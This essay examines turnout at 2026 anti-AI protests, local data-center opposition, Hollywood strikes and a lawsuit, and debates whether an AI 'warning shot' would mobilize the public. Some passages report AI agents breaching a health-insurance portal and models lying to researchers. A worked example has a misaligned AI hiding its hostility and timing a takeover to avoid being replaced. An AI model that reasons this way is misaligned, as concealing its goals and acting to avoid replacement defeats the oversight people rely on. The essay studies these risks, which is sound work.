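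The climate group Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug, which campaigns against Big Tech's control of AI, held the second march on December 5. Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that they demanded immediate state controls on AI and on the growth of data centers. The marchers also feared losing jobs, according to Kumar (2026) in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*.

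| Date in 2026 | Place | Reported turnout | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 | London | More than 300 | PauseAI (2026) |
| October 20 | San Francisco | About two dozen | KQED |
| November 21 | London | About 1,000 | CiudadCCS and Mills |
| December 5 | London | Hundreds | Mills |

These figures are rough. *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's own review, also puts the February crowd at around 300, but a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) recalled marching with "thousands of other people". PauseAI's number is much more believable because organizers rarely understate their own crowds.

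The two reports for November agree, but neither says who counted, and both may be repeating PauseAI's estimate. Nobody seems to have published a proper count for the December protest. Kumar calls it huge but gives no number, and Mills says hundreds attended. The San Francisco figure comes from a journalist but covers only one of the 50 places. If the average rally had 100 people, about 5,000 took part nationwide.

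The two Downing Street marches followed the same route two weeks apart. PauseAI's was about a possible future catastrophe, while the December march was mainly about harms that Pull The Plug says are already happening. *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, from Pull The Plug, lists these as misinformation, surveillance, the theft of copyrighted work and damage to the environment. PauseAI's march was apparently at least as large. That is slight evidence that a severe future threat can draw as many people as milder present harms, but the organizers were different, and some people may not have wanted to march twice in two weeks.

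### Data centers and the people who live near them

A sign outside OpenAI's San Francisco office read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". People who live near proposed data centers have been protesting on similar grounds for several years, and they have achieved more than the marchers.

Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition to data centers in the United States, counted $64 billion worth of projects that had been blocked ($18 billion) or delayed ($46 billion) amid such opposition by March 2025. It found 142 groups fighting data centers in 24 states. In the next three months, it counted 20 more blocked or delayed projects, worth $98 billion. The energy news site Heatmap counted at least 25 projects canceled after local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024.

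The dollar totals come from developers' announcements, which can be inflated, and a project that fails amid protest may have failed for lack of electricity or money. But in some cases protest clearly mattered. In August 2025 about 1,000 people came to a public meeting in Tucson, Arizona, about a huge data center called Project Blue, and two days later the city council voted unanimously against it. The crowd was about the size of PauseAI's largest, in London, but Tucson has about 550,000 residents and London nearly nine million, so it was about 16 times as large a share of the city. The victory was only partial, because the developer kept pursuing the site outside the city's jurisdiction, though with a cooling system that needed much less water.

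Water was an obvious worry in a desert city. Residents elsewhere have also cited higher electricity bills, constant noise, falling property values and the loss of farmland or open space. The opposition crosses party lines. Data Center Watch found that 55 percent of the elected officials who had come out against particular projects were Republicans and 45 percent were Democrats.

These residents are in much the same position as the 125 people living beside the incinerator site, since each has a lot to lose and some influence over a local decision. Someone who fears that AI will kill them has much more at stake, but has to influence a national government or a treaty, so self-interest alone gives them less reason to march.

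However, these residents do not necessarily all oppose AI. Many would presumably have fought a warehouse that used as much water and made as much noise, and some may use AI every day. Still, the data centers have given AI's critics a local target and possible allies. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, among the partners in the October walkout.

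### Strikes, job cuts and a lawsuit

The largest collective actions in which AI was a major issue were the Hollywood strikes of 2023. About 11,500 screenwriters struck for 148 days, and the actors' union, with about 160,000 members, joined them with a 118-day strike of its own. Pay was at least as important as AI in both strikes. The writers won a rule that studios can't require them to use AI, and the actors won the right to consent to digital copies of themselves and to be paid for them. Video game performers then struck for almost a year from July 2024, mainly over AI.

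These are counts of union members, not people on picket lines, so they can't be compared directly with turnout at a march. They do show how existing organizations can mobilize people. The unions already had members, staff and a contract with an expiry date, and they could discipline anyone who kept working. As a result, a screenwriter who would never have gone to a march about AI could end up refusing work for five months.

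Many other people whose work AI threatens have no such union. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) describes artists and activists who began by complaining online about "AI slop" (poor-quality AI content) and went on to run coordinated campaigns over copyright, jobs and creative control. Organizing is even harder for people starting their careers, because a graduate who can't find a first job has no employer to strike against and may never learn whether AI was the reason. More than a third of graduates in a survey cited in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* thought AI was threatening their career prospects.

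Some opponents have turned to the courts, where the number of supporters matters less. On November 12, 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

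Public Citizen had also been a partner in the October walkout, so it tried both protest and a lawsuit within a month. A lawsuit is a fairly good answer to free riding, because a few lawyers can seek a collective good without first persuading thousands of people to turn out. But it isn't mass mobilization, and we can infer little from it about how many people would join a protest.

### How many of the worried take part

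Concern about AI was widespread well before 2026. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults in June 2025, 50 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that August, 71 percent worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

The concerned half of American adults is more than 130 million people. If the rallies of October 20 averaged 200 people each, a generous estimate, then 10,000 people attended in all, or about one in 13,000 of those concerned. Near Three Mile Island, 13 percent of the residents who opposed the restart belonged to a group working against it. Joining a group isn't the same as attending one rally, and those residents lived beside the reactor, but the gap is too large for these differences to plausibly explain all of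 it.

Free riding is part of the explanation, as with any collective good. Another part is that the polls measure a fairly mild attitude. A person can be more concerned than excited about AI because of fake photographs or homework, without wanting anyone to stop building it. The people who did turn out also wanted different things. At the Boston walkout, organizers expected speeches on jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety, according to NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026). Such a range of topics can bring several groups to one rally, but it may also leave a worried person unsure what the rally is for.

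### Before and after the September disclosures

The AI incidents that came to light in 2026 offer a rough test of whether bad news about AI mobilizes people. In June an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The date of the disclosure is more useful for a comparison than the date of the breach, because the public couldn't react before it heard about the incident.

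Stories about AI agents hacking companies were also prominent in September, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit and warned that AI could soon wipe out humanity. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports an Anthropic researcher's warning that the chance of human extinction within a decade was greater than 10 percent. Campaigners gathered at Downing Street on September 15.

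According to Foot, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, said that after three years of fairly steady growth everything had "completely changed". Foot doesn't give a source for the sign-up figure, which probably came from the campaign itself, but a surge of roughly this kind seems likely.

The effect on marches is much less obvious. Attendance grew from two people in 2023 to about 300 in February 2026. That is just over seven doublings, or one every four or five months if the first protest was in the middle of 2023. It then grew from 300 to 1,000 by November, which is about 1.7 doublings in nearly nine months, or one every five months. By this measure, attendance grew no faster after the disclosures than before them.

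That starting point is unfair because two extra friends would have doubled the first protest. If the crowds had instead been doubling every seven months, they would have reached about 710 by November, and the events of September would account for the remaining marchers, roughly 300. That is a real increase for a small campaign but tiny compared with the number of sign-ups. Even if only 20,000 people signed up, and every marcher in November was one of them, 95 percent of the new supporters stayed away. Some lived too far from London, and marching takes much more time than signing a form.

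This kind of comparison can't separate the effect of the incidents from the effects of everything else that happened at the same time. The hacking stories, Coxon's resignation and the estimate of extinction came close together, and journalists covered them as one subject. Students also returned to universities that month, which would help any campaign with young supporters. The disclosures also continued, so there is no clear period after them to use for comparison. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

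It also can't show what would have happened without the news. PauseAI could improve on it fairly easily by publishing its daily sign-ups by country. If sign-ups rose first in the countries where a story broke first, that would be good evidence that the story contributed to the rise. Researchers could then make a comparison similar to the one of four countries after Chernobyl.

### Which of the three views fits

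Nearly everyone who has come out against AI has named something they stand to lose, whether it is water, work or their lives. This fits the loss view, but it doesn't explain why a threat to a town's water supply has drawn a larger share of residents than a threat to everyone's survival. Einwohner and Maher's dimensions of threat help explain the difference. The people at a data center hearing know when the harm will come and whom it will affect, and they can see how to stop it. Extinction is a far more severe threat, but people disagree about when it might arrive and whether marching would help.

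People also disagree about whether the threat is real. Foot mentions skeptics who thought the warnings might be a marketing ploy, and Miller called this suspicion "totally understandable". Coxon's resignation may have mattered because it is hard to accuse someone of advertising AI after they quit an AI company to warn about it.

Events in Britain give the opportunity view some support, but their timing is a problem for it. On September 12, IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that more than 70 parliamentarians were pressing the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards on superintelligent AI. Three days later, as campaigners stood outside Downing Street, his deputy Louise Haigh said the government needed to "heed the warnings". Both events suggest that the movement had elite allies, which may have encouraged people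 to march in November. However, Miller dated the rush of new supporters to the week before Haigh spoke, when the warnings were in the news. The politicians were probably responding to the same alarm as the public, so the political opening seems to be at least as much a result of the threat as a separate cause of protest.

In the United States, the October walkout came two weeks before the November 3 midterm elections, when candidates for Congress had a strong reason to listen. The timing is suggestive, but midterm dates are fixed years ahead, so organizers can plan around them whether or not they make success more likely. If the elections were an opening, rallies should have been larger in closely contested districts than in safe ones. The San Francisco rally drew two dozen protesters in a safe district, which is consistent with the theory, but one rally can't confirm it. The February march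 in London took place without an obvious political opening.

Organization explains more about who acted and where. In October, when Irreplaceable was only about two months old, it listed 22 partner groups, including the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the union National Nurses United. Most of the well-known partners existed long before anyone marched against AI. Pull The Plug's sign-up form for December invited people to join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, which is a sensible way to recruit people through groups they already belong to.

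But organizations listed as partners on a web page do not necessarily bring their members into the street. National Nurses United alone has more than 200,000 members, but lending a name to a walkout takes far less effort and money than phoning members and hiring buses. PauseAI UK was running on about £100,000 a year, and in early 2026 it had only enough money to last until the end of June. The Hollywood unions, by contrast, committed their members to months without pay.

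Data centers are the hardest case for a strict version of the organizational view, because many of the groups fighting them are small and local, and neighbors often formed these groups only after hearing of a plan. As in the South African townships, a threat seems able to create some of the organization needed to resist it. It probably helps that a few dozen neighbors with a lawyer can be enough to delay a data center, whereas nobody knows how many people it would take to pause AI.

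## Would a visible AI threat galvanize opposition?

Some critics of AI expect large protests only after a serious but survivable AI disaster, which they call a *warning shot*. Nothing on that scale has happened yet, so most arguments about its effects are analogies with other disasters. A few studies of opinion about AI give more direct evidence.

### The hope that a disaster would unite people

The computer scientist Stuart Russell says in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that the head of one AI company expects governments not to intervene until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and sees such a disaster as the best case. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*, Russell says the executive thinks it would get governments to regulate.

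The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne have made a more careful version of the argument. They argue that people are unlikely to support a ban on advanced AI research until they can see that AI does harm. Every accident that safety researchers prevent would therefore remove a chance to win a ban, so safety work could make extinction more likely. On this view, it may be better to let accidents happen and campaign on them. Sterri and Skjelbred set out and criticize this argument in *Automation and Its Discontents*.

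Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is morally permissible to allow serious harm in the hope of galvanizing opposition, because that benefit is so uncertain. They also think few accidents would have the intended effect. Companies can call an accident that kills a handful of people a glitch and fix it, and after one that nearly kills everyone, it may be too late to rein the technology in.

Chernobyl mobilized many West Germans but very few people in the Netherlands, where the government still postponed its decision on new power stations. An AI disaster might therefore lead governments to regulate, as the executive hopes, without mobilizing many people.

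Politicians might act even without a disaster. An online essay, *Warning shots*, argues that on most issues they can wait for one because their own lives aren't at stake, whereas advanced AI could kill them too. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures. This is some evidence that politicians would act early, but it was a lobbying success and is little evidence of whether the public would turn out.

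### How people might explain a disaster away

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, argued in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (2025) that most disasters would cause confusion. In her example, an AI system running intensive-care equipment kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this will minimize costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power outage and another a faulty update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest, and others start a debate about end-of-life care.

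Elmore thinks a warning works only if people already know what such an event would mean, recognize it quickly and can see what to do next. West Germany's reaction to Chernobyl fits this account well, because the anti-nuclear movement had spent years telling people what an accident would mean.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect people to draw the wrong lesson from an AI disaster. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that a superintelligent AI wouldn't make a clumsy mistake that people could survive, so a survivable disaster would probably involve a much weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for instance, AI companies could blame the terrorist and ask for permission to build better defenses faster.

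Yudkowsky and Soares's main precedent is COVID-19. Scientists still dispute whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance that it did should have led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. As of August 2025, such research continued largely unhindered around the world, and the issue had become more partisan. The pandemic is a good example of a shock that failed to produce a particular policy, but it is weaker evidence about how people would respond to an AI disaster with a known cause.

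*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay, argues that a disaster would serve as a warning only if it came early enough, made a strong impression, was sudden, surprised people, looked like the fault of AI, and turned people against AI development. A pandemic that someone created with AI would probably not meet the last two conditions, because investigators might never prove that AI was involved, and doctors would probably use AI to fight the disease.

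Suppose each of these six conditions has a 70 percent chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that one disaster meets them all is then

0.7⁶ ≈ 12 percent.

That estimate is probably too low, because the conditions tend to go together. A sudden event, for example, usually makes a stronger impression. And if ten disasters each have a 12 percent chance of galvanizing opposition, the chance that at least one does is about 71 percent, provided that each failure doesn't make the public less responsive to the next disaster.

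In *The Lemoine Effect*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most easily alarmed people raise each concern about AI too early, so others rightly dismiss it and then keep dismissing it after the technology has improved. They named the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's AI systems was sentient.

The rush of sign-ups to PauseAI in September 2026 counts against a strong version of this claim, because the public had heard years of warnings by then. But few of the new supporters marched, so the rush doesn't show that a larger shock would lead to mass protests.

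People might also split along party lines. A second essay titled *Warning shots*, about risk in an age of "epistemological collapse", suggests that people who no longer share a view of reality are less likely to unite behind a warning. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analyzed a 2023 German survey and found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment. But officials from both parties have joined the American fights over data centers. Partisanship may matter less when a harm is local and easy to see, or the issue may be too new for the parties to have taken sides.

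### Losing influence one step at a time

Other writers doubt there will be a clear moment to resist. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. If AI does more of this work, companies and states have less reason to look after people.

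Competition can bring this about without any AI system plotting against anyone. A company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that lets AI make decisions faster, and a country that holds back falls behind its rivals. Efforts to fix one problem can also make another worse. For instance, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

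The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that AI will be best at goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing the number of crimes people report. Pursuing that goal far enough could lead a police force to suppress complaints instead of preventing crime. People would vaguely sense that something was wrong, but there might never be a "discrete point" at which most of them agreed on it. Many would also get richer for a while.

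In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička replies that such scenarios portray people as too passive. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička expects similar conflict over AI, perhaps between people whose livelihoods depend on it and people it has displaced. The displaced may organize better than earlier workers did, because many will be highly skilled professionals.

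The example of the machine breakers makes it unlikely that everyone would submit quietly, although Jedlička acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived. Christiano also expected "significant populist pushes for reform", but thought most would be poorly directed. The main disagreement is therefore about whether resistance would work.

One reason a visible AI threat might not galvanize opposition is that AI can take away people's bargaining power. The Hollywood writers' strike worked because the studios still needed the writers. If studios could make the same films with AI, a strike would only save them money. Workers could still vote and march, but Kulveit and colleagues expect both to put less pressure on governments as governments come to need people less.

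Sterri and Skjelbred think the speed of automation will decide whether workers resist. They expect rapid job losses to unite workers across countries, because so many people would suffer the same shock at once. If the losses are slow, they expect some people to find new work, governments to buy off others with small concessions, and the rest to blame themselves for not learning new skills. They suggest that people who want a ban might do well to support faster automation in the short run, though they call this "ethically dubious".

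Their prediction about slow losses is more convincing than their prediction about fast ones. Unemployed people have rarely protested in large numbers, and losing a job cuts people off from the workplace where a union could organize them.

### An open attack and a slow transfer compared

Einwohner and Maher's five dimensions of threat offer a way to compare an openly hostile AI system with a slow transfer of jobs and decisions to AI.

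| Dimension | Openly hostile AI system | Slow transfer to AI | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Favors mobilization | Works against it until incomes fall | Opinion data on AI |
| Temporality (timing) | Favors it | Works against it | Analogy |
| Applicability (who feels at risk) | Mixed | Mixed | Protest against AI |
| Malleability (whether action seems useful) | Mixed | Mixed | Analogy, plus strikes over AI |
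| Credibility | Favors it if the cause is clear | Mixed | Analogy, plus reactions to AI news |

People seem willing to believe that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe if its development went unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 percent, and estimates rose most among people who knew least about the subject. However, people who choose to attend such a talk aren't typical, and the survey doesn't show that anyone acted on their new opinion.

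*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talk of extinction won't build a mass movement and that campaigners should emphasize concrete harms instead. Turnout at the two Downing Street marches gives that advice little support. The two messages also may not compete. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which stories about extinction increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms.

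A slow transfer of power to AI is less frightening than a sudden one, especially if it makes people richer. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which people keep a comfortable income while losing their say over how the economy works. People in that position may see little reason to protest until their income is at risk.

As a trigger for opposition, an attack has the advantage of happening on a particular day. The 2026 essay on warning shots compares two cyberattacks that didn't involve advanced AI. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. The outage left little impression abroad outside the security community. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The pipeline was undamaged, but the company shut it down, and drivers lined up for gasoline. The essay infers that visible disruption to everyday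 life makes the strongest impression. By the same reasoning, people may get used to a slow transfer, as they do to unusual weather.

It is less clear which threat people would see as applying to them. A hostile AI might threaten everyone, but a much larger share of residents has turned out against a data center planned nearby than against extinction. A slow transfer affects one occupation at a time, so its first victims are easy to identify, as the Hollywood writers were. Workers in other occupations may feel safe until they are affected too, and by then the first group may have little bargaining power left.

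Whether people think they can change the outcome depends on the details in both cases. People have good reason to resist a hostile system that operators could still shut down. If the system looks unstoppable, they may concentrate on protecting their families, as many people did in the ghettos. The Hollywood contracts show that workers can limit how employers use AI. But Sterri and Skjelbred describe an "anticipatory helplessness" in which workers don't bother to retrain because they expect AI to take the next job too. Such workers may also see protest as pointless.

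An open attack would also make the danger much easier to believe in, once people knew that AI was responsible. With a slow transfer, people can see the layoffs but disagree about the cause. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that a gradual loss of control has no single agent or defining event. Jedlička adds that the true cause of a layoff matters less for mobilization than what people blame. Workers might therefore protest against AI over jobs lost to bad management, or overlook AI when it was responsible.

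An openly hostile system seems much more likely to mobilize people, mainly because the threat would be sudden and hard to deny. But a system trying to succeed would have good reasons to hide its hostility.

### Why a dangerous system might stay hidden

A *misaligned* AI system has goals that conflict with what its makers intended. If such a system could foresee that people would resist it, showing its hostility early would be a mistake. Christiano expected influence-seeking systems to start by being useful and looking harmless, for instance by earning money for their owners or giving sensible advice.

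Suppose a system would have a 10 percent chance of taking control if it acted now and a 60 percent chance if it waited two years. If there is a 20 percent chance that its makers will discover and remove it in the meantime, waiting gives it a

0.8 × 0.6 = 48 percent

chance of success, so it waits. The public sees no threat during those two years, and the system acts only when resistance has become much harder.

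Now suppose its makers plan to replace it soon, so that the chance of removal is 90 percent. Waiting then gives it only a 6 percent chance, so it does better by acting at once. A system might also act too early by mistake. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* argues that faulty AI could guarantee warning shots, and points out that ChatGPT can't always judge its own competence. If companies run many different systems, it seems fairly likely that at least one will overestimate its abilities and fail in public.

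Yudkowsky and Soares cite tests in which OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude lied to researchers. These tests show that AI can deceive people, but not that any system has a long-term plan. Researchers also can't count the deceptions they missed.

Warnings might also fail to come for reasons other than concealment. Christiano pointed out that if companies are good at catching small failures, there may never be a medium-sized one. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a more recent essay, argues, however, that the old assumption that there would be no meaningful warnings now looks weaker, partly because AI systems are much better at some tasks than others. A system might be good enough at hacking to do real damage but too poor at planning to hide it.

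### What opposing AI would cost the people who rely on it

People who rely on AI have something to lose if a campaign against it succeeds. Suppose a town decides as a body whether to campaign for limits on AI. Without limits, each household will lose $6,000 in wages. A campaign would raise the chance of getting limits by 20 percentage points, which is worth

0.2 × $6,000 = $1,200

to each household. It would cost each of them $200, so the town campaigns.

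If each household also receives $5,500 in payments funded by AI profits, and the limits would end those payments, the campaign carries an expected loss of 0.2 × $5,500 = $1,100 per household. The expected benefit falls to $100, and the town does nothing, although AI threatens its wages as much as before. Loss aversion could make people even more reluctant to campaign once they have lived on the payments for years, because giving up the payments would feel like a loss, while getting the wages back would feel like a gain.

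The evidence from AI users is limited. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), members of the public who used generative AI more were more opposed to banning AI systems that have subjective experience. This fits the argument about dependence, but people who already like AI probably use it more. A ban on such systems is also an unusual policy to ask about.

Kulveit and colleagues explain the political side of dependence by analogy with states that live on oil revenue. Such states need little tax from their citizens and can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. The analogy is imperfect because even an oil state needs human soldiers and police officers, who might refuse an order, whereas AI could remove that protection too.

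People who depend on the payments could still protest over them, much as the threat of Social Security cuts made older Americans more active in politics. But people defending income that comes from AI might want more AI rather than less.

### When people believe the threat too late

A threat mobilizes people effectively only if they come to believe in it while they can still do something about it. In the Warsaw Ghetto, that belief came too late. The Germans deported more than 250,000 people in the summer of 1942, most of them to their deaths at Treblinka. The main uprising began the following April, when most of the people it might have saved were already dead.

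Christiano thought something similar could happen with AI. As companies, police forces and armies automate more of their work, society may reach a point where it couldn't recover from many AI systems failing together. After that point, a misaligned system would have no reason to keep behaving well. Military leaders might discover the problem only when their orders aren't carried out.

Protest could also become less effective before people feel much need for it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict unrest and stop it before it puts pressure on them. Governments could presumably still be wrong about which crowds will form, since people often don't know how many others are ready to join. But a government with enough automated police may be able to break up protests it didn't predict.

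Sterri and Skjelbred consider the objection that a backlash over jobs would come too late, because AI could become dangerous in the laboratory before employers adopt it widely. They reply that investors will stop paying for development unless companies keep selling useful products, so mass automation should come first. The argument has some force, but investors often fund companies through years of losses if they expect large profits later. Companies can also earn a great deal from AI that makes workers faster but doesn't put enough of them out of work to start a movement.

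This problem weakens the case for waiting for a warning shot. The more convincing a disaster has to be to mobilize people, the more powerful the system that causes it will probably be, and the less time they will have to respond.

### Giving a slow transfer a date and a number

One symbolic event can make people notice a trend they have ignored for years. The essay on epistemological collapse gives the example of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Most Americans already knew vaguely of Soviet progress with bombs and missiles, but it didn't make a deep impression on them until a satellite passed overhead.

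ChatGPT had a similar effect on Elmore. Its ability to hold a conversation convinced her that AI was advancing much faster than she had thought, and within months she had quit her job and founded PauseAI US. But Elmore was unusually well prepared because she already knew a good deal about linguistics and computer science, and most people who tried ChatGPT didn't join a protest group.

A shock can also lead people to support more of the technology that alarmed them, as when the United States responded to Sputnik by racing to catch up. If Americans learned that a rival's AI had overtaken their own, many might well demand faster development instead of a pause.

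Publishing measures of AI's influence could create more regular occasions for protest during a slow transfer of control to AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the share of popular culture that people still create. The experiments about frozen lakes suggest that people would notice a yes-or-no result more than a gradual curve. A statistical agency might announce, for example, the first year in which AI made more than half of a country's lending decisions. Organizers could plan a protest for the day of the announcement, though nobody has tested whether people would come.

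Christiano's argument about easily measured goals also applies to these figures. If the public judged companies by the share of decisions that people make, a company could have an employee approve each of the AI's decisions without reading it. The official share would look reassuring while people lost control. A useful measure would therefore need independent auditors to check whether employees ever overruled the AI.

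Existing organizations would probably matter most, judging by the history of other movements. People who replied to Elmore's essay suggested keeping policy proposals ready and building relationships before an opportunity arrives. A prepared group can evidently steer the response to a shock, for better or worse. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the aftermath of the September 11, 2001 attacks, when some American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the attacks to justify it, although Iraq had little to do with them.

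Unions are the obvious candidates to resist a slow transfer of jobs to AI, but they would have to win limits on AI while employers still need their members.
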